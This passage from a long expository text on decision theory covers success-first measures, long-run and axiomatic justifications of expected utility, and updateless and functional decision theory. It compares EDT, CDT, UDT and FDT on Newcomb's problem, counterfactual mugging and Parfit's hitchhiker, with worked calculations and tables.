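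The measures used so far support this claim, since Ahmed's way of grouping participants favours EDT and Schwarz's favours CDT. Sjölander adds that neither comparison evaluates a decision theory directly, because both compare acts regardless of which theory led to them.

When an imagined choice is very different from ordinary ones, we also have to say explicitly what makes one option better than another, because we cannot rely only on the ordinary meaning of "better". *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an online essay, gives the example of a choice between floating and falling. Anyone would prefer to float, but that does not make floating a real option or a good test of a theory.

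### Putting success first

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) agrees that an explicit measure is needed and defends one. Greene argues that we should test decision theories the way pharmacologists test drugs, by giving them to comparable subjects and observing the effects. Because these tests are thought experiments, the description of the problem determines the results.

Greene takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. According to standard game theory, each player should answer at random, which wins half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say heads, so they win more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is the rational one, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

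Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about which independent variable an experiment should use, meaning what the experimenter should change. If the experimenter changes only the act, two-boxing always adds $1,000. If the experimenter changes the participant's decision theory, the accurate predictor responds to the change, and participants whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. The same is true when the boxes are transparent, so testing theories this way supports one-boxing in both versions.

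In the smoking lesion case, by contrast, Susan's decision theory has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so following a theory that rules out smoking deprives her of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer. Greene can therefore recommend both one-boxing and smoking without using the tickle defence.

Greene sets conditions to keep the test fair. Participants must have credences that match the real chances and an unlimited ability to calculate. Rewards may depend on what a theory recommends but not on which theory a person follows. This last condition excludes Schwarz's dinner for decision theorists but allows Newcomb's problem, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene therefore rejects the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality.

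The problems in this section illustrate what such a test would favour. The last column of the table shows the highest average any plan could achieve if the predictor responds to it as described.

| | Average under EDT | Average under CDT | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, R = 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Baseball bets | −$0.70 | Depends on what she expects to bet | $0.70 |
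| Box and light | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Coin and signal | 42 | 127 (Gallow's version) | 127 |
| Two boxes for sale | $0 | −$0.25 | $0 |

Neither theory has the highest average in every row. A player could achieve that by always following the plan she would want the predictor to expect. For example, she would announce Up after tails in Weatherson's game because of what she could have won after heads.

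Greene examines several theories of this kind and finds none entirely satisfactory. The philosopher Edward McClennen, for example, proposed that an agent should carry out the plans she has resolved to follow. This theory leads to one-boxing only if she hears about the predictor in time to make a resolution. Greene also limits the test to cases where the agent's theory can influence the prediction. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, the test would measure whatever produced her rather than her rationality.

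Greene's measure does not give a causalist a reason to change her mind. She already agrees that it pays to be a one-boxer before the prediction. She denies that this makes one-boxing rational afterwards, when she can change only her act. Greene tests theories this way on the grounds that it would be odd if being rational were itself a handicap. A causalist can reply that any trait can be a handicap if a predictor penalises it.

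### Enforcing a theory across a population

Sjölander defines a similar measure mathematically. A policy-maker considers making everyone follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education. The measure of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if everyone followed d. Sjölander uses it to compare EDT and CDT with a new theory, personal decision theory, under which each agent chooses the act that would be best for that particular agent, whereas EDT and CDT, as Sjölander defines them, use averages for the whole population.

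If agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose, then personal decision theory does at least as well as every other theory. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, including EDT.

Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, with a utility of 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke, and the average utility would be 0.6. If everyone followed personal decision theory, each person would choose correctly, and the average would be 1. But the assumption of correct beliefs is much stronger for personal decision theory than for CDT. A follower of CDT needs to know which act is better on average, while a follower of personal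 decision theory needs to know exactly how each act would turn out for her, so it is not surprising that she does better.

In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption can fail, because a person's decision theory may influence the prediction and therefore what is in the box. Sjölander's result then no longer guarantees that personal decision theory is best. It recommends two-boxing, like CDT, and Sjölander assumes that theories with the same recommendation lead to the same predictions. Let c be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the probability that it does so if everyone follows EDT. With the usual prizes, the averages are

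- CDT: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − c)
- EDT: $1,000,000 × (1 − e)

This assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. CDT has the higher average if c − e is less than 0.001. If c is 0.9 and e is 0.1, CDT averages $101,000 and EDT averages $900,000, as in the usual comparison.

But suppose the predictor relies only on age and education, which the policy leaves unchanged. Then c equals e, and everyone would be $1,000 better off under CDT. In both cases, the predictor could have been right 90% of the time before the policy began, so its record alone is not enough for the policy-maker to decide which theory to enforce.

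## Why an average should guide a choice made once

A policy-maker who enforces a decision theory across a population has a clear reason to care about expected value, because the average payoff per person will be close to it. But a single participant receives only one of the possible outcomes. At R = 0.9, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000, but every one-boxer leaves with either $1,000,000 or nothing. Anyone who wants expected value to guide a single choice has to explain why an amount the participant cannot receive should matter to her.

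### What the law of large numbers proves

The usual explanation relies on the law of large numbers. In a series of independent trials with the same possible payoffs and probabilities, each trial has the same expected value, μ. By the weak form of the law, for any margin ε > 0, the probability that the average payoff over n trials differs from μ by more than ε approaches 0 as n grows. The table applies this to a one-boxer who plays independent games at R = 0.9.

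| Number of games | Chance that the average is within $50,000 of $900,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.999% |

The top row shows the puzzle, and the rows below it don't solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that real trials are often not independent. If one course of antibiotics fails, for example, the next is more likely to fail too. A further objection is that the law of large numbers makes the expected average overwhelmingly probable, but not certain, even in an endless series. Someone who doubts that a high probability is a reason to act in a single case should also doubt that it is a reason to act in a series, because the whole series happens only once.

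The trials need not be identical, however. In the blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Schwarz considers a series of different decisions, such as those in an ordinary life. The total utility is still likely to be relatively close to the sum of the expected utilities if the states are independent, earlier choices do not affect which ones come later, and no decision has vastly higher stakes than the rest. Newcomb's problem probably fails the last condition, because most people will never make another choice with a million dollars at stake, so their other decisions could not make up for an empty box.

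### Peirce's cards

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a choice that nobody could repeat. A man must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and 1 black card, and the other has the reverse. A red card brings him eternal bliss and a black card everlasting woe. He should obviously draw from the mostly red pack, which gives him about a 96% chance of bliss. But Peirce found it hard to explain why, because he thought a probability was a long-run frequency, and a single draw has no such frequency.

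Peirce did not think the man's other choices would help. A person takes a finite number of risks, so a lifetime of them is only a larger single case, which could also go badly. He concluded that to reason logically about risk, people must care about an unlimited community, not only themselves. If everyone in that community chooses the mostly red pack, about 96% will reach bliss. A man who cares about all of them equally has a reason to follow the same rule, and a more selfish man can imitate him.

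The philosopher Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, finds this incredible. He would choose the mostly red pack mainly to avoid everlasting woe himself, not to support a rule that benefits humanity. If the only reason to follow probabilities were success in the long run, he adds, that reason would weaken as a person approached death and had fewer bets left to make. Saying that the man should expect bliss because it is likely this time only repeats the advice. Putnam concludes, quoting Wittgenstein's "This is where my spade is turned," that we have a basic obligation to follow the probabilities, which we cannot derive from anything else.

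Putnam seems right about the man's motives. Peirce's answer also would not work in Newcomb's problem, where Neal's conditions require a participant to care only about her own payment. But Putnam's basic obligation is not enough to justify maximizing expected utility. The card problem has only two outcomes, so the man needs only to prefer a higher chance of the better one, without averaging anything. Someone choosing between a 90% chance of $1,000,000 and a certain $500,000 has to weigh the size of a prize against its probability, and "follow the probabilities" does not determine how.

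### From one choice to many

One-boxers who appeal to the long run need a premise that connects the long run to a single choice. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica assumes that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, as long as the choice is the same each time. This lets her replace an uncertain choice with a long series whose average is almost certain. If an option clearly does worse over the series, choosing it every time is irrational, so choosing it once is irrational too.

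Erica's premise has apparent counterexamples. Suppose a tenant has just enough money for the rent, and someone offers her a bet on a fair coin that wins $200 or loses $100. She sensibly refuses, because she could be evicted if she lost. If she could make 100 such bets and settle up at the end, she would expect to gain $5,000, and her chance of losing anything would be less than 1 in 2,000. So it is rational for her to refuse one bet but not to refuse all 100. Erica can fairly reply that these are different choices, because a $100 loss matters less when other bets can make up for it. But this reply limits her premise to cases where the utilities of the separate payoffs simply add up.

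The result of a long run also depends on whether the winnings from one round are staked on the next. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes startups that have a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pay nothing. The expected return is twice the investment. An investor who puts all her money into one such startup after another will lose everything within ten rounds unless all ten succeed, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. If she instead receives a fresh £100,000 every year and invests only that, at the same odds, a single success in ten years is enough to match what she would have had by keeping the money in the bank. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

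Even where Erica's premise holds, it does not favour one-boxing. Chloe says she would reconsider if taking one box today caused the predictor to expect one-boxing tomorrow, but that this would be a different choice from the one they faced. If today's choice has no such effect, she thinks it is rational to take both boxes, whether the choice is made once or many times. She can therefore accept the premise and still disagree with Erica about which long run is the fair comparison.

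### Expected utility without repetition

According to Buchak, long-run justifications of expected utility have fallen out of favour, and arguments about consistent preferences have replaced them. These arguments use a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences between gambles, each of which she might face only once. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives a standard set of four axioms:

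- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise.

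Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of this function are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

An example shows roughly how the proof works. Give $1,000,000 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between a certain $400,000 and some chance of the million. If that chance is 0.7, then $400,000 has a utility of 0.7. Now consider a gamble with a 50% chance of $400,000 and a 50% chance of nothing. Independence lets us replace the $400,000 with a 0.7 chance of the million, which turns the gamble into a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the million. (This assumes she cares only about the final probabilities, not the number of stages.)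 Any gamble over these prizes reduces to a chance of the million in the same way, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

This removes much of the puzzle about single choices. The expected utility of 0.35 is the chance of $1,000,000 that the agent would accept in exchange for the gamble, not something she hopes to receive. Similarly, if her utility is proportional to money, valuing a 90% chance of $1,000,000 at $900,000 means only that she would swap it for a certain $900,000.

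The theorem doesn't require repetition, but it can be restated for people who define probability as Peirce did. Hu's *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective* translates each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom into one about infinite sequences of outcomes, with long-run frequencies in place of probabilities.

The argument is only as good as its axioms. Transitivity has the most familiar defence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with C, she will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back, which leaves her with what she had at the start and three pennies poorer. Schwarz notes that an agent who foresaw this would stop after the first swap, but he gives another sequence of offers in which she loses a penny even though she knows the whole sequence in advance.

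Completeness is more doubtful. Putnam imagines someone who cannot compare a religious life with a life of pleasure but who, within the life of pleasure, would prefer a responsive lover to an unresponsive one. If being unable to compare meant being indifferent, this person could not complain about having the better life of pleasure exchanged for the religious life, and then the religious life for the worse life of pleasure. Putnam answers that such exchanges take away what matters most, which is making the choice oneself.

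Peirce's example suggests a doubt about continuity. Continuity implies that a person who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to everlasting woe, must accept some tiny risk of everlasting woe for the extra dollar. Many people would refuse any such risk. This doubt doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, because a participant can clearly compare the amounts of money involved.

### The Allais choices

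Independence is the most disputed axiom. Gustafsson illustrates it with a coin toss that decides between two holidays. Adding spending money to one of them should make the prospect better, whatever the other holiday is. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, shown in dollars in the table, in which many people seem not to reason this way.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
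|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because gamble 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because the chances of winning are similar and gamble 4's prize is much larger. Yet gambles 1 and 2 differ only in the first two columns, in exactly the same way as gambles 3 and 4. The last column is the same for both gambles in each pair, so independence requires the agent to ignore it.

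No utility function fits these preferences. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of y and $5 million a utility of x. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires y > 0.10 × x + 0.89 × y, which simplifies to 0.11 × y > 0.10 × x. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires the opposite, 0.10 × x > 0.11 × y.

Savage thought people with these preferences were making a mistake. Buchak thinks they may be rational, and proposes a theory in which attitude to risk affects the value of a gamble separately from utilities and probabilities. Others keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing from gamble 2 means missing a million that was almost certain, which could be much more painful than getting nothing from gamble 4. The philosopher John Broome worried that redescribing outcomes could excuse any preference, and suggested allowing it only when the difference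 between the outcomes justifies the preference.

Gustafsson defends Savage's verdict by putting the two choices into one problem. Suppose the agent would pay $1 to act on her preference in either choice. A fair coin toss determines which choice she faces. After heads, she can have gamble 2 for free or pay $1 for gamble 1. After tails, she can have gamble 3 for free or pay $1 for gamble 4. She pays either way. Before the toss, this plan gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus $1 in every case. Never paying would give her the same chances without the fee.

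This is a strong argument against someone who makes each choice separately. But a defender of the Allais preferences could have the agent decide before the toss never to pay, and keep to that plan afterwards. This amounts to rejecting independence for single acts while still accepting the comparison between whole policies.

### Which probabilities belong to an act

The theorem applies to gambles whose probabilities are already fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the participant chooses between acts, and the dispute is about which gamble each act amounts to. At R = 0.9, taking one box is a 90% chance of the million under EDT, and taking both is a certain $1,000 plus a 10% chance of the million. Under CDT, the chance of the million is the same for both acts.

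An evidentialist and a causalist can have the same preferences over gambles and satisfy every axiom. They would still choose differently, because they match the acts to different gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents EDT and CDT as two ways to define the probability of an outcome, supposing that the agent performs an act.

Savage's more elaborate theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences instead of taking them as given, does not settle the matter. Its version of independence concerns acts and states, and EDT guarantees it only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Imposing it with the full and empty boxes as the states would assume the causalist's answer. Buchak mentions a 1999 theorem by Joyce that covers both evidential and causal expected utility, so this kind of consistency among preferences does not favour either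 side.

### Agents that play many rounds

Choices really are repeated in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program tries to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a new kind of agent, called infra-Bayesian, on Newcomb's problem. It can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy whose worst result across those hypotheses is best.

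In the test, the transparent box is worth 1 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability, p, of taking one box. The predictor reads this policy, not the act that the agent goes on to perform. If R is its accuracy about agents that always choose the same way, it fills the opaque box with probability p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − R). The average reward is therefore

10 × [p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − R)] + (1 − p).

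If the predictor's accuracy is R, always taking one box earns an average of 10 × R, and always taking both earns 11 − 10 × R. One-boxing is better when R is above 0.55, the threshold Neal gives for a large prize ten times the small one. At R = 0.9, one-boxing earns an average of 9 and two-boxing earns 2. Over 1,000 rounds at each level of accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

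The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it could calculate the best policy before the first round instead of learning it from experience. Aryal and colleagues contrast its success with the performance of a CDT agent, which they expect to take both boxes and miss the large reward. But the agent selects its policy before the predictor responds, and at that stage causalists favour one-boxing too.

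An agent that actually learned the value of each act by repetition could end up taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor reads policies perfectly, and the agent takes one box in a random 95% of rounds. The predictor knows this percentage but not what the agent will do in a given round, so the opaque box is full about 95% of the time, whichever act the agent takes. The agent then earns an average of 9.5 when it takes one box and 10.5 when it takes both. If it shifts towards the act with the higher average, the predictor fills the box less often, but taking both boxes still pays 1 more. The agent keeps shifting until it almost always takes both boxes and earns little more than 1. This fits a 2021 result by James Bell and others, which Aryal and colleagues cite, that agents that learn this way can settle only on ratifiable policies.

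The same rounds therefore support one-boxing if we average the rewards of whole policies, and two-boxing if we average the rewards of acts under one policy. More rounds would make both averages more precise without showing which should guide the agent once the predictor has filled the boxes.

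## Choosing a policy before knowing which branch is real

The best policy may require an agent to give up money when she knows she will get nothing in return. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor tosses a fair coin, tells the agent that it landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay on tails. The predictor is honest, can work out what she would do in a situation that never arises, and will never meet her again.

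| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first figure in the last column is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. But once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, her credence in heads is 0, and she should refuse under both EDT and CDT. Under EDT, paying is still evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, but the prediction affects her winnings only after heads. Under CDT, paying only costs her $100. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem but agree here because the prediction can no longer affect her winnings.

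If she had heard about the game early enough, she would have committed to paying under either theory, for example by signing a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if she refused. Paying $100 would then be the cheaper option after tails. (A causalist would sign only if the predictor had not yet made its prediction.) The LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls EDT and CDT dynamically inconsistent because their followers refuse an arrangement they would have welcomed beforehand. Nesov's story rules out precommitment by having the agent learn about the game only after the toss.

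Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability R about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 5,000 × R − 50 dollars. Refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − R) dollars, because the predictor sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better when R is above 0.505. At R = 0.9, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing $500.

### Updateless decision theory, step by step

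Updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that is best by the credences held before any observation, and tells the agent to act on it afterwards. The LessWrong post *SUDT* sets out a simple formal version, which works roughly as follows:

1. List the possible worlds, w, and give each a prior probability, P(w). A world settles everything the agent does not choose, such as how the coin lands.
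2. List the observations after which the agent might have to choose, and the acts open to her after each.
3. List the policies, π. Each policy assigns one act to every observation on the list.
4. For each policy and world, work out the outcome, o(π, w), and its utility, u.
5. Calculate the value of each policy, Σ P(w) × u(o(π, w)).
6. Find the policy with the highest value. When an observation arrives, perform the act that this policy assigns to it.

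Counterfactual mugging has two possible worlds, heads and tails, each with probability 0.5. The agent makes a choice only when she is asked for $100, so there are two policies, paying and refusing. The table gives their values as $4,950 and $0, so under UDT she should pay. The prediction matters at step 4, where the outcome in the heads world depends on what her policy would have her do in the tails world.

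A commenter on the post noted that this set-up seems to assume that every coin toss happens before every act. The set-up can avoid that restriction by having each world specify how every coin would land if tossed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, identifies a more serious limit, which is that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A further question is which prior probabilities the agent should use.

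The SUDT post has a more extreme example, in which a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads. The predictor asks the agent to choose H or T. If she chooses H, humanity will have a wonderful future, and if she chooses T, the predictor will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have destroyed the world if it expected her to choose H after heads, and given humanity the wonderful future if it expected her to choose T. If the wonderful future has a utility of 1 and destruction has a utility of 0, the policy of choosing H has an expected utility of 0.001 and the policy of choosing T has 0.999. Under UDT, she should therefore choose T, even though she knows that this will destroy the world.

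That verdict depends on what she cares about. Another commenter imagined an agent who assigns the same utility to every outcome in worlds other than her own. Such an agent would choose H once she knew the coin had landed heads. The post's author replied that an agent's values are part of the decision problem and that a decision theory need not restrict them. The usual UDT verdict on counterfactual mugging likewise depends on the agent still valuing $10,000 in the heads branch as much as she did before the toss.

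### Why being updateless does not mean ignoring evidence

A policy can prescribe different acts after different observations, so a follower of UDT still responds to what she sees. Wei Dai, who invented the theory, illustrates this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score comes from a logarithmic rule, which rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. She therefore starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, as she would by updating.

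UDT and ordinary updating agree whenever the agent's response to an observation makes no difference in worlds where the observation does not occur. Suppose two policies differ only in what they prescribe after an observation i. The worlds without i then add the same amount to both policies' expected utility, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison. Dividing the prior probabilities of the remaining worlds by their total, P(i), gives the agent's updated credences and does not change which policy is better.

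In counterfactual mugging, this condition fails because the prize after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. She can't leave the heads world out of her calculation, even though seeing tails rules it out.

### From choosing an output to choosing a policy

Dai first presented the theory as a design for an agent that is a computer program. The agent receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The design treats the physical world as a larger program that runs the agent at various points. To evaluate Y, the agent works out how the world would go if it returned Y everywhere it runs on input X, including inside a predictor that simulates it.

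Dai also applied this to counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails swapped and the agent's account starting at $100. If the program returns "give $100" when asked, the account ends at $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it returns a refusal, the account stays at $100 after either result. The difference in averages is again $4,950.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formula for this original version, now known as UDT1:

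value of Y on input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent's program returned Y on input X. The agent uses the input only to identify which output it is considering, not as evidence to rule out histories. Dai left open how an agent should form the probabilities M, which often concern mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out. He also called the rule of maximising expected utility a temporary placeholder.

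Dai later found that choosing one output at a time could fail. Suppose someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Copy 1 might assume that copy 2 will make the same choice, making A and B both worth nothing, or that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, making both worth $10. Either way the options are tied, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then neither gets anything.

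The revised theory, UDT1.1, compares whole policies instead:

| Policy | Number 1 chooses | Number 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | A | B | $10 |
| Third | B | A | $10 |
| Fourth | B | B | $0 |

Both copies go through this list before looking at their numbers. The second and third policies are tied, but the copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they pick the second, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. UDT1 could also have succeeded if copy 1 had happened to expect copy 2 to choose B, and copy 2 had happened to expect copy 1 to choose A, but the theory doesn't provide those expectations. The six steps above already use the revised version. The revision makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, because there is only one observation to plan for.

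### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the idea that a decision and an accurate prediction of it can result from the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6,288 + 1,048. Both display 7,336, although neither causes the other to do so. A follower of FDT treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines a different prediction.

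Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causation but excludes mere correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. They treat the smoking lesion as a mere correlation too, since the lesion does not compute Susan's decision. FDT therefore recommends smoking without needing the tickle defence, and still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

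The twin prisoner's dilemma shows clearly how FDT differs from CDT. Two people who reason in exactly the same way are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects because this pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. A follower of FDT cooperates because she expects their shared reasoning to reach the same conclusion in both rooms.

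In the formula for FDT, x is what the agent has observed and f(x) is the output of her decision procedure when she has observed x:

value of a = expected utility when f(x) is set to a.

In FDT, the agent sets the output of her decision procedure, in the same way that she set her physical act in the structural equations for CDT. Anything that depends on that output changes with it, including the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem. FDT therefore gives the two options the same expected utilities as EDT, but for a different reason.

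To use the formula, the agent must know what depends on her decision procedure, and this requirement is the weakest part of the theory. If the procedure returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of such suppositions, and they assume that the agent already has a correct map of the dependencies.

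Without such an account, some cases are unclear. Neal's statistical predictor, for example, sorts people by facts such as height and birthplace. It doesn't run anything like the participant's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT could reasonably treat it like the lesion and take both boxes. But if the statistics reflect how other people with similar procedures choose, perhaps the forecast depends on the participant's procedure after all.

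### Parfit's hitchhiker and the four theories compared

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left to die as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

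If the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, the policies have the following values:

- Paying on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refusing on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Once the agent is in the city, however, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so EDT and CDT recommend refusing. If she knows in the desert that she will follow either theory, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. FDT and UDT both recommend paying, even after she arrives.

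Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, if the predictor fills the second box for anyone it expects to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. They wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. One possible reason is that the driver has saved the agent's life, so refusing to pay also seems like a betrayal. If so, intuitions about the hitchhiker are poor evidence for one-boxing, because there is no similar moral reason to leave the $1,000.

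| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, after arriving | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Take one box | Refuse | Refuse |
| FDT | Take one box | Pay | Pay |
| UDT | Take one box | Pay | Pay |

The table assumes that the agent is not bound by an earlier contract, will not meet the predictor again and cares only about the stated payoffs. EDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem also requires R to be above 0.5005 and her to have no earlier evidence that makes her choice uninformative. The FDT and UDT verdicts require the prediction to vary with her decision procedure or policy.

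FDT's verdict on counterfactual mugging also assumes that the agent still uses the probabilities she held before the toss. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula allows this because an observation changes which output she considers. When she hears "tails", she asks what her procedure should return on hearing "tails", without first setting the probability of heads to 0. If she did set it to 0, she would refuse to pay, however closely the prediction depended on her procedure.

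Timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, also lets predictions vary with the agent's reasoning, but LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes the theory's answer as seemingly undefined.

### Why "functional" and "updateless" answer different questions

A decision theory has to specify what varies with the agent's choice and whether she evaluates her options before or after updating on what she has observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats these as separate questions. "Evidential", "causal" and "functional" are answers to the first, and "updateless" to the second. Combining the answers gives six theories, with the following verdicts.

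| | Newcomb's problem | Two transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box because it is updateless, and updateless CDT gives the same verdict without FDT's unusual view of dependence. A follower of updateless CDT asks what would happen if someone set her policy, and the predictor's forecast is an effect of that policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, her policy has no causal influence on her twin's, so she defects. FDT recommends cooperating there because it treats the twins' choices as varying together.

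An agent who chooses a policy is updateless only if she also stops conditioning on what she has observed. If she already gives heads a credence of 0 when she compares policies, paying on tails still looks like a loss of $100. The published formula for FDT considers one output at a time, but it is updateless because it does not condition on the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, which matters in some problems with several agents.

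The six theories also require different kinds of knowledge. A follower of EDT, with or without updating, can in principle learn what she needs by watching similar agents. A follower of CDT would need something like an experiment that randomly assigns acts, or randomly assigns policies if her theory is updateless. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal what depends on a decision procedure in FDT's sense. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They think the two differ only in problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

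### Evidential decision theory over several steps

EDT can consider whole policies without being updateless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, studied agents that alternate between acting and observing. They found two natural ways to extend EDT to such an agent:

- Action-evidential: treat only the next act as evidence about what will happen next.
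- Policy-evidential: treat the next act and everything the agent plans to do afterwards as evidence.

In one variant of the smoking lesion, a parasite makes people sick and also fond of petting cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If he doesn't, he may later have to decide whether to pet a kitten. Under EDT, he will not pet it, because petting would be evidence that he has the parasite.

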